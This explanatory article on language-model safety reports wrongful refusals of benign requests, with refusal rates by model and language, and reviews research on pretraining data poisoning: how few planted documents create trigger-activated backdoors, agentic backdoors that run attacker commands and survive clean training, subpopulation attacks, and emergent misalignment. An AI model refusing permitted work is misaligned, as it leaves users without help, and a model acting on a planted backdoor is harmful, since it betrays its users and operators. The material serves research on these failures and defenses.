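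Phrasing can also cause wrongful refusals. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a test of harder benign requests in English, many with long justifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, Opus 4.5 refused 0.83%, and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat an elaborate explanation as a sign of deception. It may have learned this shortcut if detailed justifications mostly accompanied harmful requests in its training, but Anthropic does not say what changed between the models. However, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

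Models can wrongly refuse harmless questions most often in the same languages where they most often fail to refuse harmful ones. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 14 of its 16 refusals were in Swahili (1.5% of questions) and Zulu (2%). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

Wider safety data have helped in some experiments, though few report the effect on benign requests. In *AfriGuard*, fine-tuning improved the models' safety scores. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that refusal training reduced correctness in low-resource languages. After training on data balanced across languages, the smaller Llama model's average correctness in those languages was 1.71, compared with 2.67 for the standard version, while its English score stayed at 4.5. Training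 on English refusals alone left the average even lower, at 1.14. The larger model's average fell from 4.01 to 3.31 with the balanced data. Laboratories rarely publish what their safety data contain, so it is uncertain whether broader coverage explains the low error rates in their system cards.

### Rare phrases and poisoned documents

Scarce clean data also make poisoning easier. Anyone who publishes text on the web may add to a language model's pretraining data, much as a fake profile adds to a recommender's. Suppose a phrase occurs in n clean documents and an attacker adds k more. The average loss over the documents that contain the phrase is then

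n/(n + k) × (average loss on clean documents) + k/(n + k) × (average loss on poisoned documents)

If a particular word always follows the phrase in the poisoned documents and never in the clean ones, the loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of k/(n + k). The size of the whole corpus does not appear in the formula. The table shows the attacker's share for 250 poisoned documents.

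| Clean documents with the phrase | Attacker's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 2,250 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

As the corpus grows, n also grows for a phrase in ordinary use, so the attacker's share falls, but the share stays at 100% if nobody else uses the phrase. The formula describes only what training aims for. The model may not learn anything lasting from a single poisoned document, even though that document gives the attacker a 100% share when n is zero.

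Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, except for some of the smaller ones, which got half or double that.

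The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples it took to make Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

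These results fit the k/(n + k) argument but do not fully test it, because the researchers varied the total amount of clean data and not the number of clean documents containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues also planted only simple behaviours and did not check whether the pretraining backdoors survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so even text without the trigger has some effect.

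### Later tests of poisoned pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour and included the later training stages. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often the model ran that command at least once in 32 attempts.

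| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Backdoors can therefore survive clean safety training, and larger models were more vulnerable in this size range. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The k/(n + k) argument also doesn't fully explain how often a trigger works. The attacker's share was probably close to 100% for both triggers at this poisoning rate, yet one worked about nine times as often as the other in the largest model.

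The result does not show that 250 documents are enough to produce complex behaviours. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare string triggered the behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run of the largest model. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, although the added training stages may account for part of the difference.

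*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite relation to size when the goal was to make a model favour one named entity over a rival. After instruction tuning on clean data, about 40% of the shift in preference remained in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This may be because clean instruction data can correct a general preference but rarely include a backdoor's trigger, and so don't remove the backdoor.

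Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule, in that it depends on the share of the training corpus that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different poisoned shares ε and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to ε raised to a power that varied with model size and training time. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, their share shrinks as the corpus grows, and so does this damage.

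### Attacks on small groups

Attackers can also exploit scarce data without planting a trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks that make a model err on a chosen group of ordinary inputs. The attacker doesn't have to alter any inputs after training, and accuracy on other groups can stay high, which makes the attack hard to notice. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between those that lower a model's accuracy on all inputs and those aimed at particular inputs.

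The same arithmetic applies, with n as the number of clean examples from the group. If a model treats the group separately from all others, k mislabelled examples determine its prediction once k exceeds n, so an attacker needs few examples to target a small group. But models also generalise from similar groups, which can protect a small group or expose it further. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found large differences in vulnerability between groups in Adult, a standard benchmark dataset. A rare phrase with no clean examples is an extreme case, since ordinary data contain almost nothing to counter the poisoned examples.

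### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave broadly when no attacker is involved. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training generalizes far too broadly in this case, whereas a refusal gap occurs when safety training fails to generalize to inputs unlike its examples.

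Ordinary prompts can help distinguish a broadly misaligned model from a backdoored one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, whereas a broadly misaligned model can misbehave on everyday requests with no trigger. The remedies also differ, because searching the training data for planted documents will not help if the model learned the harmful behavior from examples that the developer chose.
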